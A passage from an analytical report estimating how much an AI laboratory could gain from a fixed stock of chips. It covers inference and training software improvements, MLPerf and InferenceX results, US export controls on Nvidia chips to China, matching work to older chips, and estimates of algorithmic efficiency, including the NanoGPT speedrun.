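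DeepSeek's R1 drafts with extra output layers inside the main model, a method called multi-token prediction. This avoids running a second model, but the developer has to train those layers together with the main model. Patel and colleagues calculated that, for R1 at 4 bits on Nvidia's software, multi-token prediction could cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057, a factor of 4.4. Part of this saving probably comes from batching, since a server that generates tokens faster can serve more users at the same speed per user.

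Quality need not suffer, because the large model checks every token. Operators can loosen the check to gain speed, but that affects the answers. Patel and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy with the ordinary check.

### Gains on unchanged chips

MLPerf is a set of speed tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the inference suite as open-source, peer-reviewed and neutral between chip designs. Companies submit their own results using software they have tuned themselves, so the figures are reviewed vendor claims, not independent measurements.

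The clearest same-chip comparison is between the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Nvidia gives these figures, in tokens per second per chip. In the offline test, the system receives all requests at once, while in the server test, requests arrive over time and it must answer within set time limits.

| Test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
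|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

Nvidia attributes the R1 gains to faster and fused kernels and to a better balance of prompts between chips. Nebius, a cloud company that works with Nvidia, achieved the 2.77 figure by running Nvidia's software on Nvidia's chips. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* treats partner results like this as independent confirmation, but they mainly show that someone outside Nvidia can reach the number. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) cautions that each chipmaker presented the April results in the way that suited it best.

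The geometric mean of the four gains is 1.7, which is a fairer summary than 2.77. Part of the largest gain cannot be repeated, because it came from narrowing the gap between the rack's live and offline rates. On R1, the live rate rose from half the offline rate in September 2025 to 82 per cent by April 2026, and closing the rest of the gap would add only another 22 per cent. On Llama, the live rate was already 96 per cent of the offline rate.

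NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims that software improvements gave up to 1.6 times more performance in the September 2026 round than in April. That was the gain on the best test. The comparable figure six months earlier was 2.77, so the gains seem to be slowing.

MLPerf also times training. Schilling (2026) reports in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that software alone improved training performance by about 20 per cent on AMD's hardware and by 20 to 85 per cent on Nvidia's in the November 2026 round. These results also come from vendors' submissions.

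SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, runs its own benchmark instead of relying on submissions. The benchmark began in October 2025 as InferenceMAX and is now called InferenceX. SemiAnalysis said it started the benchmark because new versions of serving software can come out days apart, so a single measurement soon goes out of date. *About InferenceX* adds that companies often enter fixed benchmarks with software built only for the test. InferenceX is the more independent source, but not wholly independent, because Nvidia provided access to hardware and engineers from Nvidia and AMD helped tune the configurations.

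Patel and colleagues tracked the same chips from October 2025 to February 2026 and found that the newer ones improved much more. Nvidia's H200, an older design with the H100's processor and more memory, did not improve in four months on R1 with Nvidia's software, because it was already close to its theoretical peak for that job. The newer B200's throughput doubled at some output speeds with SGLang, an open-source serving program. The maximum throughput of the GB200, in a 72-chip rack, rose by 20 per cent in a little over a month.

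AMD's MI355X nearly doubled its R1 throughput in under two months, from a weaker start, but it still struggles to combine methods. It does reasonably well with 4-bit numbers on one server, and it is competitive with Nvidia when it separates prefill from decoding at 8 bits. When it separates them at 4 bits, it performs worse at faster output speeds than a single server does, although SemiAnalysis and AMD calculate that it should do better. Multiplying the gains from individual methods can therefore overstate the combined gain. The shortfall also means that better software could get more work out of AMD chips already in data centres.

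The February 2026 results are biased in the other direction. Patel and colleagues ran the tests on random text with cache reuse switched off, so the figures don't include the large savings that agents get from caching their repeated history. InferenceX now also includes AgentX, which SemiAnalysis describes as a test of long coding work over many turns.

### Where the gains run out

No software can exceed a chip's peak arithmetic rate at a given precision. A pretraining run at 30 per cent of the 16-bit peak could become at most 3.3 times as fast, and only if no chip ever waited for data. Meta's well-tuned Llama 3 training run reached about 40 per cent. Switching to a lower-precision number format raises the peak, but a developer can make each switch only once, and there is little room to go below 4 bits.

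Reinforcement learning (RL) has lower chip utilisation than pretraining, so it has more room to improve. If both could reach 40 per cent utilisation, pretraining would improve 1.6-fold and RL 3.2-fold, counting from the midpoints of the ranges that Denain and Wu assumed. Pretraining starts higher because it is one steady stream of large matrix multiplications, and its main waste is in the network. Software can hide most of that waste by sending data while the chips calculate, as NVIDIA (2026) describes for mixture-of-experts models. In the November 2026 MLPerf round, Google reported that pretraining on its TPUs kept 96 per cent of its efficiency as it grew to 4,096 chips.

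RL spends much of its time generating rollouts, which leaves arithmetic units idle for the same reason that serving does. Its chips may also wait for a program to finish running or for the last long rollout in a group. The same MLPerf round was the first to include an RL test, in which a model learns to write code. Google generated rollouts and trained the model at the same time on 640 TPUs, and the training chips waited less than 3 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that software can remove the waiting, but the result doesn't measure how busy the chips generating the rollouts were.

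A chip comparison in that round also suggests that RL depends less on arithmetic than pretraining does. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin chip was twice as fast as the GB300 at pretraining DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.4 times as fast in the RL test. The comparison is rough because the two tests ran on different numbers of chips.

Memory bandwidth limits serving and rollouts, and the H200 seems to have reached that limit on at least one job. Software can't add memory bandwidth or links between servers. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GB200 in a 72-chip rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200, a similar chip in a server of eight. The fast connections within the rack account for most of the difference.

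Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much larger figure, estimating very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That includes gains from newer chips, smaller models that match older large ones, and models that need fewer tokens. On a fixed stock, the gains from newer chips disappear, and the other two come from changing the model rather than running the same model faster on a chip.

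### A throughput multiplier for the example laboratory

The table estimates how much more work the same chips could do after three years of better software, ignoring chip failures. It assumes that the example laboratory splits the chips it doesn't use for serving equally between pretraining and RL.

| Use | Share of chips | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 50% | 1.3× | 3× |
| Reinforcement learning | 25% | 1.5× | 3× |
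| Pretraining | 25% | 1.1× | 1.8× |
| Whole laboratory | 100% | 1.3× | 2.7× |

The low figure for serving assumes that half the serving chips are mature, like the H200, and gain nothing, while the newer half gains 1.6 times. A leading laboratory could easily be in this position. According to Patel and colleagues, the top developers already combine 4-bit numbers, separate prefill and widely shared experts, so some of the gains in public benchmarks only let others catch up. The high figure assumes that nearly all the chips are recent and that the average MLPerf gain of 1.7 times happens twice before they mature, which is generous given the slower gains in September 2026.

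For RL, the low case raises utilisation from 10 to 15 per cent of the 16-bit peak, and the high case raises it to 30 per cent, the level assumed for pretraining today. For pretraining, the low case raises utilisation from 30 to 33 per cent, assuming the laboratory already trains with 8-bit arithmetic. The high case assumes that it does not, and that switching to 8 bits raises utilisation to 54 per cent of the 16-bit peak. This is achievable because it is only 27 per cent of the 8-bit peak, and the increase is close to the best software gain that Schilling reports for training on Nvidia's chips.

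A third year of the freeze may not add much. Most of the measured gains came within about a year of a chip's release, and no new type of chip would arrive during a freeze to start the process again. Engineers would still have some kernels to rewrite for new model designs.

Faster serving could help training more than faster training software does. If serving became 1.3 times as fast, the laboratory could handle the same traffic on 385,000 chips and move 115,000 to its final run, which would more than double the size of that run. If serving became 3 times as fast, it could move 333,000. This works only if demand does not grow.

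Losing 9 to 25 per cent of the chips would lower these multipliers. After three years, the laboratory's total throughput would be about the same as at the start if gains were low and losses high, and about 2.5 times as high if gains were high and losses low.

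## Choosing work for older and export-permitted chips

A laboratory can also get more from a fixed stock by giving each chip the work that suits it. Most fleets mix different chips, especially in China, where American export rules restrict which Nvidia chips developers can buy and Huawei supplies many of their other chips.

The table compares five Nvidia chips with two from Huawei's Ascend line. Arithmetic is peak 16-bit speed in trillions of operations per second. Link speed is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with others in its server or linked group, counting both directions. The last column is the calculated maximum number of tokens each chip can generate per second when eight chips share a 70-billion-parameter model, with 8-bit parameters and 8,000-token conversations.

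| Chip | Arithmetic | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Link speed, GB/s | Writing ceiling, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 690 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 1,140 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 1,140 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 1,390 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 1,720 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | 128 | 3.2 | 800 | 1,140 |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 1,430 |

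The 950DT figures are for the best version listed in *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's chips. The 950DT has a lower 16-bit rate than the older 910C but adds 8-bit floating-point arithmetic at about 1,030 trillion operations a second, roughly half the H100's 8-bit rate. Some A100s have only 40 GB of memory and less bandwidth.

The maximum rate at which a chip can generate tokens depends almost entirely on its memory. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, but its maximum rate is about a fifth higher than an H100's. In practice, the H20 would fall further short of its maximum than the H100 would, because reaching it would take two-thirds of the H20's 8-bit arithmetic capacity.

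### What export rules have limited

The first American export controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high arithmetic rates with fast links, so Nvidia slowed the H100's links to make the H800. A year later the rules replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is the arithmetic rate relative to the chip's area (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). The new test covered the H800, so Nvidia built the H20, which has full-speed links, more memory bandwidth than the H800 and about 15 per cent of its arithmetic rate. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, citing its memory bandwidth and link speed.

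BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, has since loosened them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips, including the H20. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a chip qualifies for this review if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s and its total processing performance is below 21,000. Total processing performance is the arithmetic rate multiplied by the bit length of the operation, and is about 15,800 for the H200.

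US approval has not produced a steady supply of chips to China. Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that each approved buyer could take up to 75,000 H200s but that Nvidia had delivered none. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said these shipments had stopped. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing has also restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

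Buying used chips is not an easy way around this, because the presumption of denial still applies to exports from other countries and to transfers within China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Renting chips abroad is getting harder too. A rule that BIS released on 16 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s' worth. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the date the rule was expected to take effect.

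Chinese developers are therefore closer than anyone else to having a fixed stock of Nvidia chips, though Huawei is still adding to their total supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s on paper and less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

### Large pretraining runs

Pretraining puts the heaviest load on the links between chips, but DeepSeek still pretrained V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers designed the model around the slower links. In practice, each H800 can send about 160 GB/s within a server and about 40 GB/s between servers.

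DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across chips and needs a lot of traffic between them. Each token in V3 uses eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the 256 experts are spread over eight servers, a token might have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token's eight experts to at most four servers. The sending chip transmits one copy to each server, and the receiving chip forwards it over the faster internal links. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers halves that part of the traffic again. The software also schedules calculations to overlap with the transfers.

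Forwarding the data used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, that could otherwise have done arithmetic. The restriction on experts also limits which ones the model can choose.

DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours, or roughly 1,540 tokens a second per H800. Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion operations per token, which puts throughput at 39 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, about the same as Meta achieved on H100s. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, and throughput was below 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The H800 is therefore usable for pretraining if the developer adapts the model to it. A run on 100,000 of them would be harder, because much more of the traffic would travel between servers.

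The H20 has fast links but too little computing power. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, and coordinating that many chips would add a lot of communication. Using A100s would be less impractical because it would take about 317,000, but they lack 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and could not run V3's recipe as DeepSeek designed it.

Huawei's Ascend chips have a mixed record in AI training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI also describes CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, as far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent. Huawei has done better with its own models. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent utilisation. This is Huawei's claim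 about its own product, and its engineers know the chips better than any customer does.

The 950DT may change this. Huawei called the chip's test results good and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026), but the company cannot yet make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. DigiTimes (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, aims to train on Huawei chips.

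### Rollouts and synthetic data

Generating RL rollouts or synthetic training data is much easier to spread across older chips. Each attempt is independent, so only the chips that share a copy of the model need fast links. Connections across the rest of the fleet only have to carry new parameters out after each update and finished text back. A 10,000-token rollout is about 40 kilobytes. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, which a slow 5-gigabit-per-second connection between cities would carry in just under two minutes.

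Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this property in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with rollouts generated on chips that outsiders contributed from around the world.

*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested RL on a mixture of 24 A100s, 24 L40Ss and 16 L4s. The L40S and L4 are cheaper Nvidia cards with slow links and much less memory bandwidth than the A100. The software measures the speed of each chip and connection, estimates how long thousands of possible layouts would take and picks a fast one. It tends to give training to the chips with the highest arithmetic rates, and it gives slower chips smaller batches of rollouts so that the others don't have to wait for them.

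HetRL trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters 3.2 times as fast, on average, as existing reinforcement learning (RL) systems on the same 64 chips. Most of the advantage came when the researchers slowed the connections to imitate chips scattered across Europe and the United States. With normal connections, HetRL was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast when rollouts and training overlapped. The tests used short answers to school mathematics problems and don't show how a mixed fleet compares with one made up entirely of new chips.

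Overlapping rollouts with training keeps more chips busy, but the rollouts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can reduce accuracy. Dividing the chips into separate pools limits the hardware each job can use to half in *CTRL*'s (2026) example of four chips split evenly between rollouts and training. *CTRL* instead runs both jobs on the same chips at once and keeps training data that is not in use in the server's main memory. Sharing makes most sense when all the chips are alike. A laboratory with many old chips loses less by separating them, since they would be poor at training anyway.

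The H20, H200 and 950DT suit rollouts better than an H100, judged by the writing ceiling. The 910C matches the H100, and an A100 reaches about 60 per cent of the H100's ceiling. Cards such as the L4 can handle small models but are impractical for large ones.

### Serving small and large models

Small models are the easiest to place. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on one chip of any type in the table, and the speed of links between chips doesn't matter. An A100 would generate tokens at about 60 per cent of an H100's speed.

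Memory size is the first limit on running large models. DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits, which is more than eight A100s, H100s or H800s can hold. Eight H20s, H200s or 910Cs have enough memory. DeepSeek spreads the model over 32 H800s to process prompts and 144 to generate answers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each H800 processes about 4,000 new prompt tokens a second, or 9,200 including cached tokens. DeepSeek has reported about 1,850 output tokens a second per H800.

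That paper also reports a test of R1 on the 910C, which processed about 6,700 prompt tokens and generated about 1,940 output tokens a second per chip. These results come from a tuned test and the H800 figures from a live service, so the comparison doesn't prove that the 910C is better. But the two chips have similar output speeds, as expected from their similar memory bandwidths. Both speeds exceed the table's ceiling because DeepSeek's models compress the attention cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is about a fifth of what the table assumes.

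Slow links limit how fast each user receives an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most about 67 tokens a second per user on chips connected by ordinary 50 GB/s network cards. If each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, sending them to nine experts and back takes about 121 microseconds. Two batches take turns on the network, so each of the model's 61 layers takes at least 242 microseconds. The theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second per user with the links in a 72-chip Blackwell rack. A developer that sells fast responses therefore needs its newest chips for them, while 67 tokens a second is enough for overnight jobs and rollouts.

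An operator can also split one request between chip types, using one to process the prompt and another to generate the response. The H20 is good at generating text but slow at processing prompts. It would need at least 3.8 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.6 for an H100. Huawei's 950PR, which has less than half the memory bandwidth of the related 950DT, has the opposite strengths, and Huawei sells it mainly for processing prompts.

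### Evaluations and small experiments

Evaluation is also mostly generation, and the attempts are independent. A suite of 228 tasks with six attempts at each, like METR's, is 1,368 separate jobs, which a developer can run on any chips that can hold the model. The developer needs to check that the older chips run the model at the same precision as the chips that will serve it. An A100 can't use 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a model converted to 8-bit integers to run on one might score differently.

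Small training experiments suit A100s because a run that fits in one server doesn't use the slower network between servers. Suppose an experiment needs 10^21 FLOP, about a 300th of GPT-3's pretraining. At 30 per cent utilisation, eight A100s would finish it in about 15 days and eight H100s in five. A100 servers are therefore useful for testing many ideas at once when no result is urgent. They are a poor choice for experiments that each depend on the last, or for testing methods that rely on 8-bit training. Ascend chips can run small experiments too, but researchers may have to rewrite code written for Nvidia's software.

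### Moving the example laboratory's rollouts

Suppose that A100s provide 100,000 of the example laboratory's million H100-equivalents. Each A100 counts as 0.315 H100-equivalents, so the laboratory has about 317,000 of them, all running small experiments. Its RL uses 250,000 H100-equivalents of newer hardware, and four-fifths of that, or 200,000, is assumed to generate rollouts.

An A100 is worth 0.61 of an H100 for generating tokens, so the A100s could do the work of about 190,000 H100s and take over nearly all rollout generation. This would free 190,000 H100-equivalents of better hardware. The small experiments would need 100,000 of them, leaving a net gain of 90,000, or 9 per cent of the fleet. If the laboratory gave the whole gain to its final run, that run would grow from 2.3 × 10^26 to about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, provided the freed chips were at sites with fast enough links.

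The gain depends as much on software as on which A100s the laboratory owns. With 40 GB versions, the same exchange would free only about 130,000 H100-equivalents, leaving 30,000 after the experiments had moved. If the A100s reached only half as large a share of their maximum writing speed as the H100s did, the gain would disappear, and the laboratory would do better to leave the experiments where they were.

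## Improving data and training methods

Better data and training methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given result, so they can keep improving models after the supply of chips stops growing. Algorithmic efficiency has risen quickly for more than a decade, but training compute also multiplied over those years, and some of the efficiency gains may have depended on that growth.

### Measuring the fall in compute

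To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers must fix a level of model quality. In pretraining, they usually measure quality by the loss on a fixed sample of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the sample. At a loss of 3.28, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27.

Loss comparisons only work between models that split text into tokens the same way, and they favour models trained on text similar to the test text. Benchmark scores avoid both problems and also reflect gains from post-training, but they are noisier, and developers can train for a particular benchmark.

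*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate. It covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates a gain of about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The best guess in a later Epoch AI essay is 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

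The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis finds the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach it, then fits a trend line through them. The compute needed falls by a median factor of 16 a year across score levels, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average. After allowing for other evidence, MIRI estimates a factor of 20, with an interval from 2 to 200.

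Part of the disagreement comes from thin data. Ho and colleagues modelled capability as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute and b is the quality of the methods. If better methods add 10 points in a year and k is 10, the year's progress is worth 10 times the compute. If k is 5, the same progress is worth 100 times. MIRI objects that Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. Its own method has a similar weakness, since the yearly gain at individual score levels runs from about 2 times to about 30,000.

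The 2024 estimate also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower if that assumption is wrong.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's covers catch-up, or how quickly other developers reach a score that someone has already reached. These developers can train on the stronger model's outputs, and they know the result is possible. A developer at the frontier has neither advantage, so catch-up rates overstate how fast the example laboratory would progress if it were trying to build the best model in the world.

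Catch-up gains can also shift compute from training to inference. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it was more expensive to use because it generated many more tokens per answer.

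### Where the gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes to the architecture reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. They could not test mixture-of-experts models themselves, so they took a factor of about 2 from the literature. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from the studied changes, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

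Attention variants often save memory when the model runs rather than compute during training. A variant that shrinks the attention cache may therefore not show up in these measurements, even though it is valuable to a laboratory short of memory bandwidth.

Optimisers are the algorithms that adjust the parameters after each batch. Gundlach and colleagues found that using Adam, the long-standing default, instead of the simpler method it replaced also made less than a twofold difference. A newer optimiser, Muon, is beginning to displace Adam's successor, AdamW. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW.

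Better data seems to have contributed more than better training methods. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. It trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. Most of the data gain came from better extraction and filtering of web pages, for example by training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

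Their yearly figures show the same overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found. Together, data and recipes gave a 1.57-fold gain each year, or about 15-fold over six years. The total would have been 44-fold if the two gains had multiplied. Data quality may also matter less to large models, because they have more spare capacity than small ones and can absorb a lot of poor text while still learning from the rest.

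Developers can also have a model rewrite poor text instead of discarding it. In 2024, researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University had a model paraphrase noisy web pages in cleaner styles, and mixing the paraphrases with the originals made training about three times as fast. Developers can go further and train on fully synthetic text. Microsoft's phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and synthetic textbooks, followed by a small set of synthetic exercises. It solved 50.6 per cent of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 33.6 per cent for StarCoder, which had 12 times as many parameters and had trained on about a trillion tokens. However, this is one narrow test, and its problems resemble the exercises in phi-1's training data.

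Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model trains on text rich in code and mathematics. An early example is Llemma, from 2023, which was made by continuing to train Meta's Code Llama on 200 billion tokens of mathematical material, about 8 per cent of the number it had already trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on a test of competition mathematics rose from 4.5 to 18 per cent.

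In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that even the recent success of reinforcement learning (RL) owes much to data, because RL only began to work once pretrained models were good enough to earn some reward on their own.

### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is the clearest public example of progress on fixed hardware. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the code repository that hosts the speedrun, participants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100s. The speedrun started from researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

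| Date | Time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45 min | 1× |
| January 2025 | 3 min | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19× |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | 33× |
| June 2026 | 77.5 s | 35× |

The record time for the NanoGPT speedrun fell by a factor of 15 by January 2025, but only by a further factor of 2.3 in the next 17 months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the first three times, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) gives the fourth. An automated research system set the last record, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. Its developer, Recursive, announced the result in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

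Not all of the 35-fold gain is algorithmic efficiency, because contestants also made the chips busier. An early project description on Ecosyste.ms put the baseline at 10 billion training tokens, which implies

6 × 124 million parameters × 10 billion tokens ≈ 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

Eight H100s running at their full 16-bit peak could do 6.1 × 10^17 operations in 77.5 seconds, so the current record takes at least 12 times fewer operations than the baseline. The rest of the speedup, at most a factor of 3, comes from higher utilisation, which belongs with the throughput improvements already counted for the example laboratory.

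Recent records come from small changes. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, a team of Yale students describes adapting exclusive self-attention, a method from a paper by Zhai. It removes the part of an attention layer's output that only repeats information the token already carries. The original version left the loss just above the target, so the students let the model learn how much of that part to remove and applied the method to more layers. This cut the scheduled run from 1,440 steps to 1,410 and the time by about 0.6 seconds. Most of the roughly two dozen other ideas they tried made the run slower or the model worse.

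Even small gains can take many attempts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest where they could change only the optimiser and a few settings. The agents used about 14,000 H200-hours and cut the required steps by 2 per cent, from 2,990 to 2,930. The example laboratory's 400,000 experiment chips could supply that much compute in about two minutes, so it would have enough compute for many such searches.

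It is much less clear that the methods would work in a large run. The example laboratory's final run is nearly 400 million times larger than the speedrun record. Several optimisers the students tried keep slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, so they failed in a run of about 1,450 steps but might do well in a longer one. Methods that succeed in the speedrun can also fail in a larger run, because contestants tuned every setting to one small model and one target. The speedrun also never runs short of text or loses a chip halfway through. Prime Intellect's staff write in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that they have no strong conviction that methods found this way scale or would be useful in real training.

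### Gains that need larger runs

An improvement can help a large training run more than a small one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. If f(C) grows with C, a developer can measure rapid algorithmic progress just by making its runs bigger.

Researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. At the scale of the largest runs of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77 times. Most of the other improvements they tested gave roughly the same gain at every size.

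Another gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. A 2020 rule from OpenAI favoured large models trained on relatively little text, which wasted more compute in larger runs. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the rule in 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, and account for a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. The move to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The first two make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 is only about 10 per cent a year over a decade.

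If this is right, a freeze would remove most of what people have measured as algorithmic progress. The example laboratory would keep the full advantage that Transformers have at 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but that advantage would stop growing when its runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly gain by that measure is zero. New methods that help only at large scale would also be harder to discover without large runs.

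However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the conclusions depend on trends holding over about five further orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out data and post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had checked its own data for gains that grow with scale and found the effect negligible. Capabilities have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

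*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different possibility, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. The paper illustrates the pessimistic case with an extreme model, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further does nothing. But if researchers choose what to look for, a freeze would lead them to look for methods that help at the size of run they can do.

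The speedrun gives this idea some support. Its contestants were limited to one tiny scale and still cut the operations needed by a factor of at least 12, without better data. That is a larger reduction than Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale for all their changes combined. The contestants achieved most of their reduction in the first year.

### Where human text runs short

Larger runs need more text. With C the compute, N the number of parameters used per token and D the number of training tokens, C ≈ 6ND. If the best result for a given compute needs r tokens per parameter, then

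D = √(r × C ÷ 6)

*Slowdown After 2028* puts r, the number of training tokens per active parameter, at about 40 for an ordinary model, the figure Meta found for Llama 3, and perhaps 240 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token. With 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the example laboratory would want about 39 trillion tokens for the ordinary model and 96 trillion for the mixture-of-experts model.

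Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion before 2023, most of it low-quality text. The ordinary model would have just about enough good text, while the sparse one would have to go through 40 trillion tokens 2.4 times. A 2023 study found that training on the same text five times worked nearly as well as training on five times as much new text, but it used much smaller collections. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) reports that, in practitioners' experience, more than about two passes harm mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones.

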